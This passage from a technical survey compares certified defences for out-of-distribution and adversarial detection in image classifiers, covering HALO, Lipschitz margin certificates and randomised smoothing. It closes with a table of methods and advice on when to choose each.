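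*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) retrains the classifier instead. During training it attacks both kinds of image, making familiar ones look OOD and OOD ones look familiar. It also trains on familiar images moved twice as far as the attack moved them, with labels from an ordinary classifier, to keep the network from becoming stable over too wide a region. Its average AUC was 3.2 points higher than the next best method's without attacks and 7.1 points higher with them. Like ATOM and ACET, HALO offers no proof that a stronger attack would fail.

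### Lipschitz bounds and the margin method

If a network has a known Lipschitz constant L, moving its input by a distance r changes its output by at most L·r, which would make OOD certificates very simple. Suppose a discriminator has L = 1 for l2 distances and gives an OOD image a logit of −3. Within a radius of 0.5 the logit is at most −2.5, so q is at most 7.6% and ProoD's formula limits the confidence to 16.8% with ten classes. The certificate takes one forward pass and no sampling. It is difficult, however, to build a network with a small known constant that still separates in-distribution from OOD inputs.

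Most existing Lipschitz methods do not certify low confidence on out-of-distribution inputs. LipShiFT, the transformer from section 3, certifies that the predicted class of an in-distribution image does not change. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) certifies that a detector will catch an altered in-distribution image if the alteration changes its class.

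Their October 2026 method uses the margin, which is the highest logit minus the second highest. Suppose an attacker alters a correctly classified image of a dog, with a change of l2 length at most ε, so that it is classified as a cat. The cat logit started below the dog logit and can gain at most c·L·ε on it, where c is a fixed constant, so the altered image's margin is at most c·L·ε. A detector that rejects every input with a margin of at most c·L·ε therefore catches every such attack.

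This argument does not apply to OOD inputs, because an OOD image may have a large margin before anyone alters it. Even if its margin m is small, an attacker can raise it to as much as m + c·L·ε, which is above the threshold unless m is zero. Certifying that OOD images are rejected would require a higher threshold, and the detector would then also reject more of the familiar images.

The guarantee is complete only for networks with a known global constant. The known global bounds for ordinary classifiers are too large to be useful, so Zhang, Zhu and colleagues estimate a local constant for each input. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every successful attack in the tests, but only 62% to 82% of these rejections were formally certified. At ε = 0.5, one detector also rejected 93.6% of unaltered images. Adversarial training of the classifier reduced this false alarm rate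 to 32.2%. On an ImageNet transformer at ε = 0.1, the rate was 3.6%. The method ran 9 to 20 times faster than randomised smoothing on ImageNet.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Changes covered | Networks allowed | Work per certificate | Certifies OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP training (GOOD, ProoD) | l-infinity ball | GOOD: shallow network; ProoD: any classifier plus a small discriminator | about two passes through the certified network | yes |
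| CCU | ellipsoid fitted to the data | any classifier plus density models | 200 distances | yes, but only far from the data |
| Functional Lagrangian | l-infinity ball or a family of noise distributions | small networks with few classes, including random ones | minutes | yes |
| Randomised smoothing | l2 ball, with high probability | any | thousands of passes | yes, with a fixed radius |
| Margin method | l2 ball | any, but a full guarantee needs a known Lipschitz constant | much less than smoothing | no |
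| ROSS, HALO | none | ROSS: any; HALO: needs retraining | no certificate | no |

If an attacker can change every pixel slightly, ProoD is the sensible default because it works with a large classifier and needs no sampling. GOOD is worth considering when a shallow network is accurate enough and the OOD images, such as house numbers, look very different from the training data.

CCU suits systems whose main risk is input unlike any real data, such as static from a broken camera. Verification after training makes sense for auditing a small network on a limited number of images when retraining isn't allowed or the network has random weights or dropout.

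Smoothing is the best option for a large pretrained model when the relevant changes are small in l2 distance and the operator can run thousands of evaluations per image. The operator should fix the radius in advance and certify low-confidence images as well. If attacks on familiar images are also a concern, DISTRO is attractive because it combines a denoiser with ProoD's discriminator and keeps the l-infinity certificate for OOD inputs.

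The margin method suits systems where the main danger is an altered familiar image, such as a stop sign with a sticker, and where false alarms do little harm. When nobody requires a proof, ROSS is the easier choice for an existing classifier and HALO for one that can still be retrained.
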